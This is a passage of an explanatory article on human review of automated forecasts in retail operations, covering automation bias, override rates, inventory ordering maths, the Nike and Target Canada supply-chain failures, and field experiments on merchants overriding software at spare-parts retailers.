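# Human review of automated forecasts and recommendations in operational decisions

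## What human review is and the two ways it can fail

In human review, a person examines an automated output and can accept, change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. A change or rejection is called an override. In many shops, for example, software forecasts how much of each product customers will buy the next day and proposes an order. An employee confirms the proposed quantity, say 40 punnets of strawberries, or enters a different one before the order goes to the warehouse. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and lenders use similar reviews, and European law requires human oversight of some of their systems.

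Organisations have a person review the system's output partly because someone has to answer for the decision. They also hope that the person and the system together will do better than either alone, which is called complementarity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, lists that hope among several flawed assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A badly arranged pairing can combine the slowness and bias of people with the inflexibility of software.

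### Forms of review

The strawberry order isn't placed until the employee acts. Engineers call this human-in-the-loop review, because a person must act on each output before it takes effect. The usual alternative is human-on-the-loop monitoring, which *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes as placing a supervisor over the system's aggregate behaviour. In a shop, the orders would go out automatically at ten in the evening unless a planner noticed something odd in the totals and stopped them. A company can also check a sample afterwards. For example, someone at head office might compare fifty of last month's orders with what sold. This can only improve later orders, because the sampled ones have already been filled.

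Approval before each action gives the most control and takes the most time. If a store has 3,000 products and each confirmation takes ten seconds, an employee would spend more than eight hours a day on confirmations alone. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop control degrades into rubber-stamping at high volumes, and high-volume settings are where organisations deploy these models. Rubber-stamping means approving outputs without the examination that approval implies. The EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as an example. From 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

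### The four outcomes of a review

A rubber-stamped order may still be good. Whether a review helped depends on the quality of the system's output and what the reviewer did with it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output was right** | A good order goes through | A good order gets worse (underreliance) |
| **Output was wrong** | A bad order goes through (overreliance) | The reviewer corrects the error |

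An order quantity need not be exact to count as "right", but it must be close enough that the employee's change would have made it worse. An employee can also recognize that a figure is wrong and still change it to a worse one. If the software proposes 40 punnets and the store will sell 30, an employee who cuts the order to 10 has replaced an error of 10 punnets with an error of 20. Experiments with yes-or-no decisions cannot show this, because rejecting a wrong answer always produces the right one.

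The labels in the table need tighter definitions because luck affects how every forecast turns out. Overreliance is accepting an automated output that the available evidence should have led the person to correct. Underreliance is rejecting or changing an automated output that was better than the person's own judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates why the available evidence matters with two loan applications that have identical details and the same recommendation to lend. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Judged by results alone, a loan officer who accepted both recommendations relied on the system appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases beforehand. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded standard, which depends on whether the person or the system could be expected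 to do better given what was known at the time. By that standard, an employee who confirms 40 punnets before a hot Saturday that nobody foresaw has not overrelied on the forecast, but one who confirms them after seeing posters for a street festival has.

Researchers disagree about whether an employee should accept everything from an excellent system. Fok and Weld argue that this can be a sound strategy if past experience shows that the system is usually more accurate than the employee. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, counts it as mere compliance, because appropriate reliance requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect. On either view, such an employee has little to do as a reviewer. Fok and Weld concede that deferring on past performance alone can never produce complementarity, in which the person and the system together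 do better than either would alone. A company whose reviewers work this way is therefore paying for review that doesn't improve on the system's output.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose three stores each receive 1,000 proposals in a week, and the employee in each store changes ten, so all three report an override rate of 1%. In the first store, the software made ten bad proposals and the employee caught them all. In the second, it made 100 bad proposals and the employee caught ten. In the third, the employee confirmed nearly every proposal without reading it and changed ten good ones on a hunch.

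*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a system is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. Suppose the system gets two of three yes-or-no decisions right, and the reviewer rejects one of its answers. The reviewer ends up with three correct decisions if the rejected answer was wrong, but only one if it was right.

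The range of possible final accuracy narrows as overrides become rarer. If a system is right 95% of the time and reviewers override 1% of its outputs, final accuracy must fall between 94% and 96%. A low override rate therefore means that review has barely raised or lowered accuracy, but it doesn't show whether there were errors to correct.

Acceptance can also reflect agreement rather than deference. An employee who would have ordered 40 punnets anyway and confirms a proposal of 40 has not deferred to the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that the human recommendation was different. Computing it requires a record of the person's judgement from before they saw the software's figure. An ordinary order log contains only the proposal and the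 final quantity, so agreement and deference look the same in it.

An override rate is more informative when compared with a measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on generative models in software development, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing at all. That claim is too strong when the operator has seen few proposals. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, an attentive employee who sees 200 of them has roughly a four in five chance of meeting no error. If the employee had seen 10,000 and overridden none, the claim would be fair. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with reviews of individual cases, because a high rate does not by itself show good oversight.

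### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of checking it against other evidence. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, laid the groundwork for the concept by arguing that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) later traced automation bias and complacency, or reduced vigilance, to shared mechanisms of attention and decision-making. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe two kinds of error that the bias produces in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion without verifying it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. If a shop runs out of charcoal because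 the software never proposed ordering any, that is an error of omission, and it will not appear in override statistics because there was no output to override.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Beforehand, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. *Overcoming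 Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same three researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This supports giving reviewers an override whether or not their changes improve the results.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, so aversion is not a general dislike of machines. People may trust an algorithm until they see it fail, as Dietvorst and colleagues supposed, which would make the findings compatible.

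This is also why one workplace, and even one person, can both overrely and underrely on automated forecasts. After months of unremarkable milk orders, an employee learns to confirm them without looking. After one bad forecast leaves crates of strawberries in the bin, the same employee may cut the strawberry proposals for weeks. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar mixture among quiz teams with AI assistants, with strong teams tending to underrely on the assistants and weak teams to overrely. Overall, the teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct.

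Frequent overriding can also have other causes. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual, and she connected this with the value people place on their own skill. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) describe an unprejudiced supervisor who may still never find out that the machine is better. For example, a doctor who overrules a recommendation to perform a biopsy gets no biopsy result to check the recommendation against. Similarly, once a product sells out, a shop's sales records don't show how much more customers would have bought.

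### What a useful reviewer needs

Some requirements must be met before a reviewer's skill can matter. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that reviewers need a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to use their authority, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer who has all of these can still make the orders worse, so three more conditions have to hold for the review to improve results.

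**The reviewer knows something that the system does not.** The festival posters are private information, meaning information that bears on the decision and that the system lacks. Common sense can also count, such as when a misplaced decimal point turns 40 punnets into 4,000. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues that, in operations generally, departing from a recommendation can improve performance when people have better information than the machine, which aversion to the machine alone does not give them. The reviewer must also weigh that information correctly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who combines private information with a recommendation imperfectly. One such imperfection is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. An employee makes this mistake by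 raising an order because last week's sales were strong when the forecast already includes those sales. Another imperfection is averaging by habit. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they know anything useful that day.

**The reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones.** Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out signals from noise. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a reviewer follows and *F* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer follows. Then

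*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) and *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first quantity, *d′*, measures discrimination and is zero for someone who follows good and bad advice equally often. The second, *c*, measures the general inclination to reject advice, and is positive for a sceptic.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this model to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When a person's first judgement differed from the AI's, the person adopted correct advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means that the high rejection rate came mostly from people keeping their first opinion, and that they were only slightly better than chance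 at knowing when to change it. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21 and wrongly disagreed in 13. People ended up with the correct answer in between 17 and 18 of those 34 disagreements, while following the AI every time would have given them 21. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of reviewers must count both the errors they catch and the correct items they make wrong, because counting only the errors caught rewards suspicion.

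Some outputs are much easier to check than others. If software draws a path out of a maze, anyone can trace it. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 comparisons in which an AI explained its advice. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the team beat both the person and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, it did not beat both, and the remaining three were unclear. A demand forecast is hard to check because the sales it predicts haven't happened yet. Checking also gets harder as systems improve. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checking face-recognition matches caught fewer of the algorithm's false matches as its security setting became stricter, presumably because the false matches that remain at a strict setting are pairs of faces that look alike.

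Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for being largely conceptual work and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Records from shops and warehouses, where a bad override means lost stock or sales, therefore deserve extra weight.

**The reviewer keeps looking.** Knowledge and discernment don't help an employee who has stopped reading the screen. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She noted that making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also did not favour raising the failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would then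 stop trusting the system. Constant checking can also hurt performance. She described a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made every decision themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

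## How following a wrong forecast leads to stockouts: Nike and Target Canada

The employee who reviews tomorrow's strawberry order usually sees a single number. That number is the demand forecast, plus an allowance for forecast error, minus the strawberries already in the shop. Each of these can be wrong on its own, and a reviewer can look for different signs of each kind of error.

### From forecast to order

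The right allowance depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. A stockout, in which a product's stock reaches zero, costs the shop the profit on every sale it then misses. A surplus costs it something for every unit left over, through waste, markdowns or storage. The critical ratio combines the two costs:

critical ratio = cost of one unit short ÷ (cost of one unit short + cost of one unit left over)

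The best order is the quantity that will cover demand with a probability equal to a ratio called the critical fractile. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compute this ratio from the profit margin on a unit and the cost of holding a unit for one period.

Suppose daily demand for a product follows a normal curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. A missed sale costs $4 and a leftover unit costs $1, so the critical ratio is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8, and the best order covers demand on 80% of days. That level is 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the shop orders 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117 units. One more unit would have a 20% chance of selling, which would save $4, and an 80% chance of being left over, which would cost $1. The expected gain and loss are both 80 cents, so ordering more would not help. The shop still runs out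 on one day in five and loses an average of about 2 sales a day.

If the forecast is 70 and nobody questions it, the software adds the same 17 units and orders 87. Customers still want 100 on average, so the shop runs out on about 74% of days and loses sales of about 16 units a day. The table compares this with a forecast that is too high by the same amount.

| Forecast | Order | Chance of a stockout | Average lost sales | Average left over | Average daily cost |
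|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 87 | 74% | 16 | 3 | $68 |
| 100 | 117 | 20% | 2 | 19 | $28 |
| 130 | 147 | 1% | under 1 | 47 | $47 |

For this product, a forecast 30 units too low adds $40 a day to the cost, and one 30 units too high adds $19, so a reviewer gains more by catching low forecasts. But the 17 extra units, which planners call safety stock, can look like a mistake to an employee who knows that the shop sells about 100 a day. If that employee cuts the order from 117 to 100, the chance of a stockout rises from 20% to 50% and the daily cost from $28 to $40. If the low forecast has produced an order of 87 and the employee raises it to 100, the daily cost falls from $68 to $40. Whether changing the order to 100 helps therefore depends on the forecast's error, which the order screen may not show.

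One empty shelf is weak evidence of such an error, because a correct order also runs out one day in five, but several stockouts in a row are much stronger evidence. If each day's demand is independent, three in a row will happen 0.8% of the time with a correct forecast and about 41% of the time with the forecast of 70. An attentive employee who gets daily deliveries could therefore find the problem within days. When deliveries take months, the company has committed to many more orders before the first shelf is empty.

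The formula itself also has limits. Baek and colleagues point out that such rules depend on fixed assumptions, such as stable demand and known delivery times, and on a sales history that may no longer match current demand. If a competitor across the street closes, the average of 100 is out of date, but the software will still use it to calculate the order.

### Censored demand

Censored demand is demand that sales records miss because of a stockout. On a day when customers wanted 110 units and the shelf held 87, the till recorded 87. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of an upmarket European supermarket chain, examines the effects of mistaking such sales figures for demand, which can lead store staff to order less than the software proposes. Simple software can make the same mistake, and whether it recovers depends on the critical ratio.

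When the shop orders 87 of the product with the forecast of 70, it sells about 84 a day on average. If the software treats 84 as demand, it adds the safety stock of 17 and orders 101 next. Sales then rise to about 92, and the following orders are about 109 and 113. Orders settle near 114, a little short of the correct 117, and the shop runs out on 24% of days instead of 20%. Orders largely recover because the safety stock lets sales exceed the forecast on some days.

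The outcome is different for a product that is expensive to throw away, such as fresh fish. Suppose a missed sale costs $2 and a leftover costs $3, which makes the critical ratio 0.4. The best order is then about 95, slightly below average demand, and the shop accepts that it will run out on 60% of days. Average sales are about 89. If the software takes 89 as the new average demand, it orders 84. In the next two rounds it orders 77 and then 70. (This assumes that the software keeps the standard deviation at 20. If it recalculated the spread from the censored sales, orders would fall more slowly, but they would still fall.)

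The first forecast for the fish was right, so a reviewer had no initial error to catch. Checking the forecast against sales afterwards would make things worse. The software forecast 100 and the shop sold 89, then it forecast 89 and the shop sold 82. A reviewer with only those figures would conclude that both forecasts were too high and would have a reason to cut the next one further. The shop would also waste very little fish, which looks like good management.

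The missing information is when the fish ran out. According to the supermarket study, forecasting methods for censored demand estimate lost sales by extending the rate of sales from before the stockout. If a shop is open for 12 hours and sells all its remaining 60 portions in the first six, the method estimates demand at 120. That is too high if most customers come in the morning, so a good system also needs to account for how sales are normally spread over the day. The study notes that the resulting proposals may look excessive to someone who has seen only the sales. Baek and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by letting the decision maker see demand even during a stockout, which a shop normally can't do.

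### Wrong stock records

Before placing the order, the software subtracts the shop's recorded stock from the target, but the record may be wrong. Suppose the forecast and the allowance are both right and the target is 117 units. The record lists 60 units, but theft and breakage have left only 20. The software orders 57, so the shop starts the day with 77 and has an 87% chance of running out.

A larger error can stop orders altogether. If the record lists 117 units and the shelf is empty, the software orders nothing. Nothing sells, so the recorded stock never falls, and the software orders nothing the next day either. The correction for censored demand does not help, because the record shows no stockout. A simple forecasting method may even treat the zero sales as a drop in demand.

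A planner at head office who checks the forecast, the target and the order will find them consistent, even when an employee walking past the shelf can see that it is empty. The employee's private information is useful only if they can correct the record or persuade someone else to.

### Nike's planning software, 2000–2001

Nike had to forecast sales much further ahead than a grocer does. Nike's *Form 10-K* (2001), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes a "futures" programme in which retailers ordered five to six months before delivery. The programme covered 86% of Nike's US footwear shipments that year, excluding two smaller brands. Independent factories, almost all abroad, made the shoes. CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, a later magazine account, puts the manufacturing cycle at nine months. Nike therefore had to order some shoes before retailers had committed to them.

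In June 2000 Nike began using new demand and supply planning software from i2 Technologies. On 26 February 2001 it warned investors in a *Form 8-K* (2001) that profit for the quarter would be between $0.34 and $0.38 a share, down from the $0.50 to $0.55 it had expected. The company blamed the new systems and processes for shortages of some products, surpluses of others and late deliveries. According to Duvall's *Nikes Supply Woes Could Signal Broader Trend* (2001), Nike put the lost revenue at $80 million to $100 million, about 4% of the quarter's sales. The Los Angeles Times' *With Big Software Projects, Firms Find Haste Makes Waste* reported that Nike had made 5 million pairs of spring shoes that no one had ordered, while popular models such as the Air Force One ran short.

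A bad forecast could explain Nike's surplus, but not all of its shortages. *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002), a federal judge's ruling on a shareholder lawsuit, quotes the explanation that Nike's finance chief, Donald Blair, gave investors. Blair said that Nike had ordered too many shoes before it had firm orders from retailers. He called shortages the major short-term issue. Customers had already ordered some of the models that were short, but Nike had failed to order them from the factories in time. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped with those shoes, because Nike already knew the demand.

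#### Lost and duplicated orders

CIO's account of the technical failures draws on court papers filed by shareholders of Nike and i2. The i2 programs for predicting demand and planning production used different business rules and data formats. Recording a single entry could take a minute, and the system often crashed because it had to handle so many products. It ignored some factory orders and duplicated others. It also deleted ordering data after six to eight weeks, so planners could not look up what they had asked each factory to make.

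These are the plaintiffs' allegations. King dismissed the complaint because it did not show in enough detail what Nike's executives had known, but allowed the plaintiffs to file a new one. King did not decide whether the software had failed as alleged. But Nike's spokesmen confirmed part of the story. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Nike Accuses i2 of Being a Bad Fit*, they said that staff had placed some orders in both the old and new systems, creating duplicates, and that other orders had been missed.

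There is less evidence that the forecasts themselves were poor. A bank analyst who had been talking with people inside Nike argued in the magazine CFO that the company had given the software inadequate data. A manager at TaylorMade-adidas Golf, which was also installing i2's software, thought that Nike had asked for too much detail and tried to forecast too far ahead. He had heard this from i2's consultants, who had an interest in blaming Nike. Both explanations are plausible, but neither source compared a forecast with what customers ordered.

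#### The supplier's reply

i2 accepted part of the blame. Its finance chief, Bill Beecher, told CFO that he did not want to claim the company was "100 percent responsible". He said that Nike had not used i2's template for the apparel industry and that the customized installation had put the software under strain. He also conceded that i2 could have been more forceful in directing the work. In IT World Canada's *Nike blames financial snag on supply chain project*, an i2 spokeswoman said that Nike had asked for the customization and that i2's software made up only about 10% of a $400 million project. Nike later gave CIO a much lower figure for the i2 system, $10 million.

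Nike's managers eventually agreed with some of this. The company had installed i2's software while running its old systems, instead of waiting for a larger replacement from the German software company SAP. Roland Wolfram, a Nike vice president, told CIO magazine that the i2 project had seemed easier because it was smaller. Gordon Steele, the head of information technology, said Nike could probably have taken more time and done better on software quality, and acknowledged that the planners could have had more preparation.

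Weak demand for Nike's shoes played a part as well, although probably not in the February warning. Nike had earned $0.52 a share in the same quarter a year earlier, so its original guidance of $0.50 to $0.55 was already a forecast of no growth, which Philip Knight, the chairman, attributed largely to weak US footwear sales. Nike blamed the disruption for the further drop. It had an obvious interest in blaming software rather than weak demand, but it gave a more balanced account in its annual report, where it attributed a 4.2% fall in US footwear revenue, about $142 million, to both lower demand and the planning system.

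#### What a reviewer could have caught

A duplicate order is much easier to check than a forecast. If retailers have ordered 100,000 pairs of a model and the factories have instructions to make 200,000, a planner can see that the difference needs explaining without predicting anything. The same comparison would reveal a model that retailers had ordered but no factory was making. About 200 Nike planners used the system, but they needed a reliable record of past factory orders to make the comparison, and if the shareholders' account is right, the software was deleting that record.

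People at Nike noticed the problems. According to the complaint, the two managers in charge of the installation complained to i2 repeatedly before the system went live, and Nike brought in consultants in November 2000 to build databases that bypassed parts of it. Nike told CIO that it had fixed the faults by that month. By then the wrong orders had already gone to the factories, and the losses came in the following quarter. The company had to sell the surplus at a discount and send some late shoes by air, which according to the complaint added $3.25 to $7.25 to the cost of each pair.

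A review would have had to catch the errors before the factories started work. It isn't clear from any of these accounts whether Nike's planners accepted the bad orders without checking them, which would be overreliance, or checked them and couldn't tell they were wrong.

Nike changed how it used the software afterwards. In the spring of 2001 it moved short- and medium-range planning for most shoes into the SAP system, which relied more on actual orders and invoices. Wolfram told CIO that the company runs its models on historical data, "and then people look at it to make sure it makes sense". Planners trusted the models more for steady sellers and relied more on their own judgement and conversations with retailers for new or volatile products. This division is sensible because a new shoe has no sales history and a retailer may have information that isn't in the model.

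Nike kept the i2 planner for its apparel business, and the best-documented failures were orders that the system lost or duplicated. The case therefore doesn't support CIO's broader conclusion that software which predicts demand from past sales "doesn't work well anywhere".

### Target Canada, 2013–2015

Target, the American discount chain, opened 124 stores in Canada in 2013 and filed for creditor protection there in January 2015. *Why Target failed in Canada* (Wahba, 2015) reported a $5.4 billion writedown. The most detailed account is *The Last Days of Target*, for which Castaldo interviewed close to 30 former employees a year after the filing. They spoke anonymously and Target declined to comment on specific issues, so many of the details depend on their memories.

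Target had bought well-regarded forecasting and replenishment software, but it needed years of sales history, which the Canadian stores didn't have. For the opening orders, buyers used projections from the US headquarters. According to a person who knew the process, those projections treated the new stores like established American ones, even when they were in out-of-the-way places and had to win customers from competitors. Some buyers also asked suppliers, who assumed Target would sell twice as much as Zellers, the chain whose leases it had taken over. A former employee recalled that once the company had committed to so many stores, it felt it had to assume sales would be good.

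So people made the worst forecast in this case, and little trust in an algorithm was involved. The forecast was also too high, which in the worked example above leads to leftovers and almost no stockouts, but Target Canada had both leftovers and stockouts. Its three distribution centres overflowed and trailers waited outside to unload, while customers complained about empty shelves.

#### Faulty product data

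Goods often could not get from the warehouse to the shop because the product data were wrong. Target stored the details of about 75,000 products in SAP's software, with dozens of fields for each. Junior staff, many straight out of school, collected the details from suppliers under a tight schedule. They entered inches instead of centimetres, mixed up length and width, and sometimes chose the wrong currency. An internal team estimated that the information was accurate about 30% of the time, compared with 98% to 99% in the US.

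Castaldo gives the example of an employee who orders 1,000 toothbrushes and mistakenly records that they will come in ten boxes of 100, when the supplier sends four boxes of 250. The warehouse software has no matching shipment, so workers cannot process the boxes. They set them aside in a "problem area", and the store shelf stays empty even if the forecast was perfect.

Target responded with a human review of its product data. In the autumn of 2012, before the first store opened, it stopped other work in the merchandising division for a "data week" and had staff confirm every field with suppliers. A buyer might have 1,500 products with 50 to 80 fields each, or 75,000 to 120,000 entries. Even at five seconds an entry, checking them would take 104 to 167 hours. The review ended up taking two weeks and removed the worst errors, but individual departments needed further rounds of checking the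 next year.

An automatic check would have suited much of this work better. In 2014 Target installed a tool that blocked bad entries, such as a product code with a missing digit, before they reached SAP. Its American systems already had such checks. A former employee said time constraints had delayed the tool at Target Canada. A program can count the digits in a code reliably, which would have left staff free to question suppliers about entries that looked valid but were wrong.

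Castaldo also reports a dispute over responsibility. Accenture, the consultancy that led the SAP installation, said it had completed the work successfully and that an independent review had found no connection between Accenture and the problems.

#### The replenishment switch

Stores also had software that tracked stock and determined when shelves needed refilling. It relied on the exact dimensions of every product and shelf, but many of the recorded dimensions were wrong. When the first three test stores opened, the failures were so obvious that Tony Fisher, the president of Target Canada, had the system switched off. Employees then checked each shelf by hand, which was slow and produced its own errors. Target turned the system back on later that year. Switching it off was reasonable given how poor the data was, although it was expensive.

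Some business analysts at head office used a similar switch to make their figures look better. It controlled a feature of the replenishment system that told the distribution centres to send more of a product when a store ran out. Target judged the analysts by the percentage of their products that were in stock, and a low figure could bring a call from a vice president. With the feature off, the system did not report a missing product as out of stock, and the store got no new delivery. Two people involved in the discovery thought some analysts may have switched it off by mistake, since the software was new to everyone.

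An override rate would not have revealed this, because it doesn't include orders that the software never proposes. The analysts had also removed the warning that would have alerted someone else. Their incentives mattered more than their views about algorithms, because an analyst who left the feature on and reported the shortages honestly would have been worse off.

Mark Schindele, who took over from Fisher in 2014, ordered staff to turn the feature fully on. For the first time, head office saw how low the real in-stock percentages were. A team then built a tool that recorded when the feature was on or off and whether there was a legitimate reason to turn it off, such as a seasonal product. Of the changes Castaldo describes, this came closest to a review of the analysts' own decisions. For some products, the analysts lost access to the controls.

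#### What people knew, and when

Employees at Target Canada saw the problem as it developed. Staff found the data errors in 2012. In February 2013, a month before the opening, two people at a meeting of about a dozen senior employees warned Fisher about the supply chain and the prospect of empty shelves. Neither directly proposed a delay, and the others were confident. After the stores opened, their staff phoned head office to ask why they had no stock of products that head office's merchandising software wrongly listed as available.

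Target kept opening stores even though employees knew about the errors. It had paid $1.8 billion for the Zellers leases, and every unopened store meant paying rent without making sales. Former employees told Castaldo that speaking up would have changed little because of this commitment, and that nobody wanted to be the one to halt the expansion. In the first section's terms, these reviewers had relevant information but no practical freedom to act on it.

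By the end of 2014 the systems worked much better. Target had a year of Canadian sales history, cleaner data and fuller shelves for the holiday season. Brian Cornell, the parent company's new chief executive, toured stores in January 2015 and found stocked shelves but few customers. He closed the business that month.

Customers stayed away for other reasons besides empty shelves. Wahba mentions dreary locations and unexciting merchandise, and Trade Commissioner Service's *Lessons from the greatest supply chain disaster in Canadian history* lists high prices. No source separates the losses from each cause. But if some customers left for good because of the shortages, each missed sale cost Target more than the profit on that item. In the worked example, raising the cost of a missed sale from $4 to $19 would raise the critical ratio to 0.95 and the best order from 117 to 133. Target Canada would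 have gained little from ordering more, though, because the extra stock would have sat in the same warehouses.

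## Two field experiments with merchants at spare-parts retailers

Nobody knows how Nike or Target Canada would have fared if their staff had overruled the software more often, or never, because each company went through those seasons only once. A field experiment can answer such questions by following the staff's decisions in some cases and the software's in others. Researchers have run two such experiments in the car-parts trade with merchants, also called buyers, who decide which parts a whole chain's stores will carry. The merchants' overrides lowered profit by 5.77% in the first experiment and raised it by 4.92% in the second.

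Car parts are hard to stock well. Each car model has about 30,000 parts, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), and most of them fit no other model. A customer whose car won't start doesn't wait for a back order, so a store without the part loses the sale. But demand is spread across so many parts that a retailer turns over its stock only about once a year. Many of the parts it stocks will sell once or twice a year, or not at all.

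### Refusing to remove a product

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a retailer whose software flagged underperforming products for removal from particular stores. The software forecast demand for each part in each store from data that included local car registrations, weather and sales history. Merchants could reject a proposed removal and keep the product on the shelf, and they rejected more than half. The retailer wanted to know whether they were acting on pride or on knowledge that the software lacked.

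To find out, the retailer took a random 15% of the stores in which the software had flagged a given product and followed the software there, whatever the merchant had decided. In the other 85%, it followed the merchant. Suppose the software flagged an alternator for removal in 40 stores and the merchant wanted to keep it in all of them. Six stores would remove it anyway and 34 would keep it. Because the comparison is between stores that had the same part flagged, it isn't biased if merchants defend some kinds of part more than others.

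The trial lasted 12 months and covered 30,731 products across 2,815 stores. The main analysis uses the 4,397 products that the software had flagged in at least 30 stores, because products flagged in only a few stores don't provide enough stores to compare.

Kesavan and Kushwaha found that the merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides helped with growth-stage products, which are new to the market, and hurt with mature and declining ones. According to George Mason University, profit on growth-stage products rose by more than 23%, but the losses outweighed this gain because the vast majority of car parts are mature or declining.

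The effects by product age are more certain than the overall effect. In the analysis of all 30,731 products, the overall loss is about 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of two. The gain on growth products is 3.7 times its standard error, and the loss on declining products is 4.0 times. The retailer set the yearly cost of holding a part at 25% of the part's cost, but the results also hold at 20% and 30%, and if a removed product counts as earning nothing. This last result implies that the parts the merchants insisted on keeping earned less, on average, than they cost to keep.

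Warranties explain the result for growth products. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealership, which buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch. An independent retailer therefore has almost no sales history for a new model's parts, but the manufacturers already know which ones are selling. They also supply the retailer, and the researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers constantly exchange this kind of information, which the software can't access. For a part that has been on sale for 15 years, the software has a long sales record, so talking to the supplier adds much less.

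Nike's planners also came to rely more on their own judgement for new products. The experiment is better evidence for that practice than Nike's experience, because it measured profit with and without the merchants' decisions.

### Changing the forecast

The second experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), took place at a spare-parts chain whose inventory algorithm used a demand forecast for each product. Merchants changed the forecast rather than the algorithm's decision. A merchant who had heard that a certain water pump was failing early could raise its forecast from 400 to 500, and the algorithm would recalculate the stock from the new figure.

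The experiment covered 17,476 products (SKUs), 96 suppliers and 24 merchants. Forecasts for products in the automated group went straight to the algorithm, while merchants could first change the forecasts for products in the other group. The two groups were similar in margin, inventory and supplier size, and growth products made up 3.3% of the automated group and 2.9% of the other. These averages imply that about one product in seven was in the automated group.

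On average, each product was added to about five stores and removed from about 21. Most changes were removals, as in the first experiment, but here the merchants influenced the changes only through the forecast.

Kesavan and colleagues report that profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes than under full automation. Automation also did worse in all seven of their alternative calculations, though the size of the difference varied a lot. Among other things, these calculations varied the holding cost, trimmed extreme values and left out products with no sales.

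The merchants in this experiment changed the forecasts of about 80% of established products, a higher rate than in the experiment where overrides lost money. Treating frequent overriding as a sign of trouble would therefore have misled a manager comparing the two experiments.

### When a change reduces the error

The appendix to the 2025 paper works out when a merchant's changes will make forecasts more accurate. Let *X* be the software's forecast and *X\** the true demand. The software's error is

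ε = *X* − *X\**,

which is positive when the forecast is too high. The merchant adds a change η, which is negative for a cut. The new forecast is *X* + η and its error is ε + η. By the usual rule for the variance of a sum,

var(ε + η) = σ²(ε) + σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Without the merchant, the variance of the error would have been σ²(ε). The review has therefore changed it by the other two terms, σ²(η) + 2 cov(ε, η), and it has helped only if their sum is below zero:

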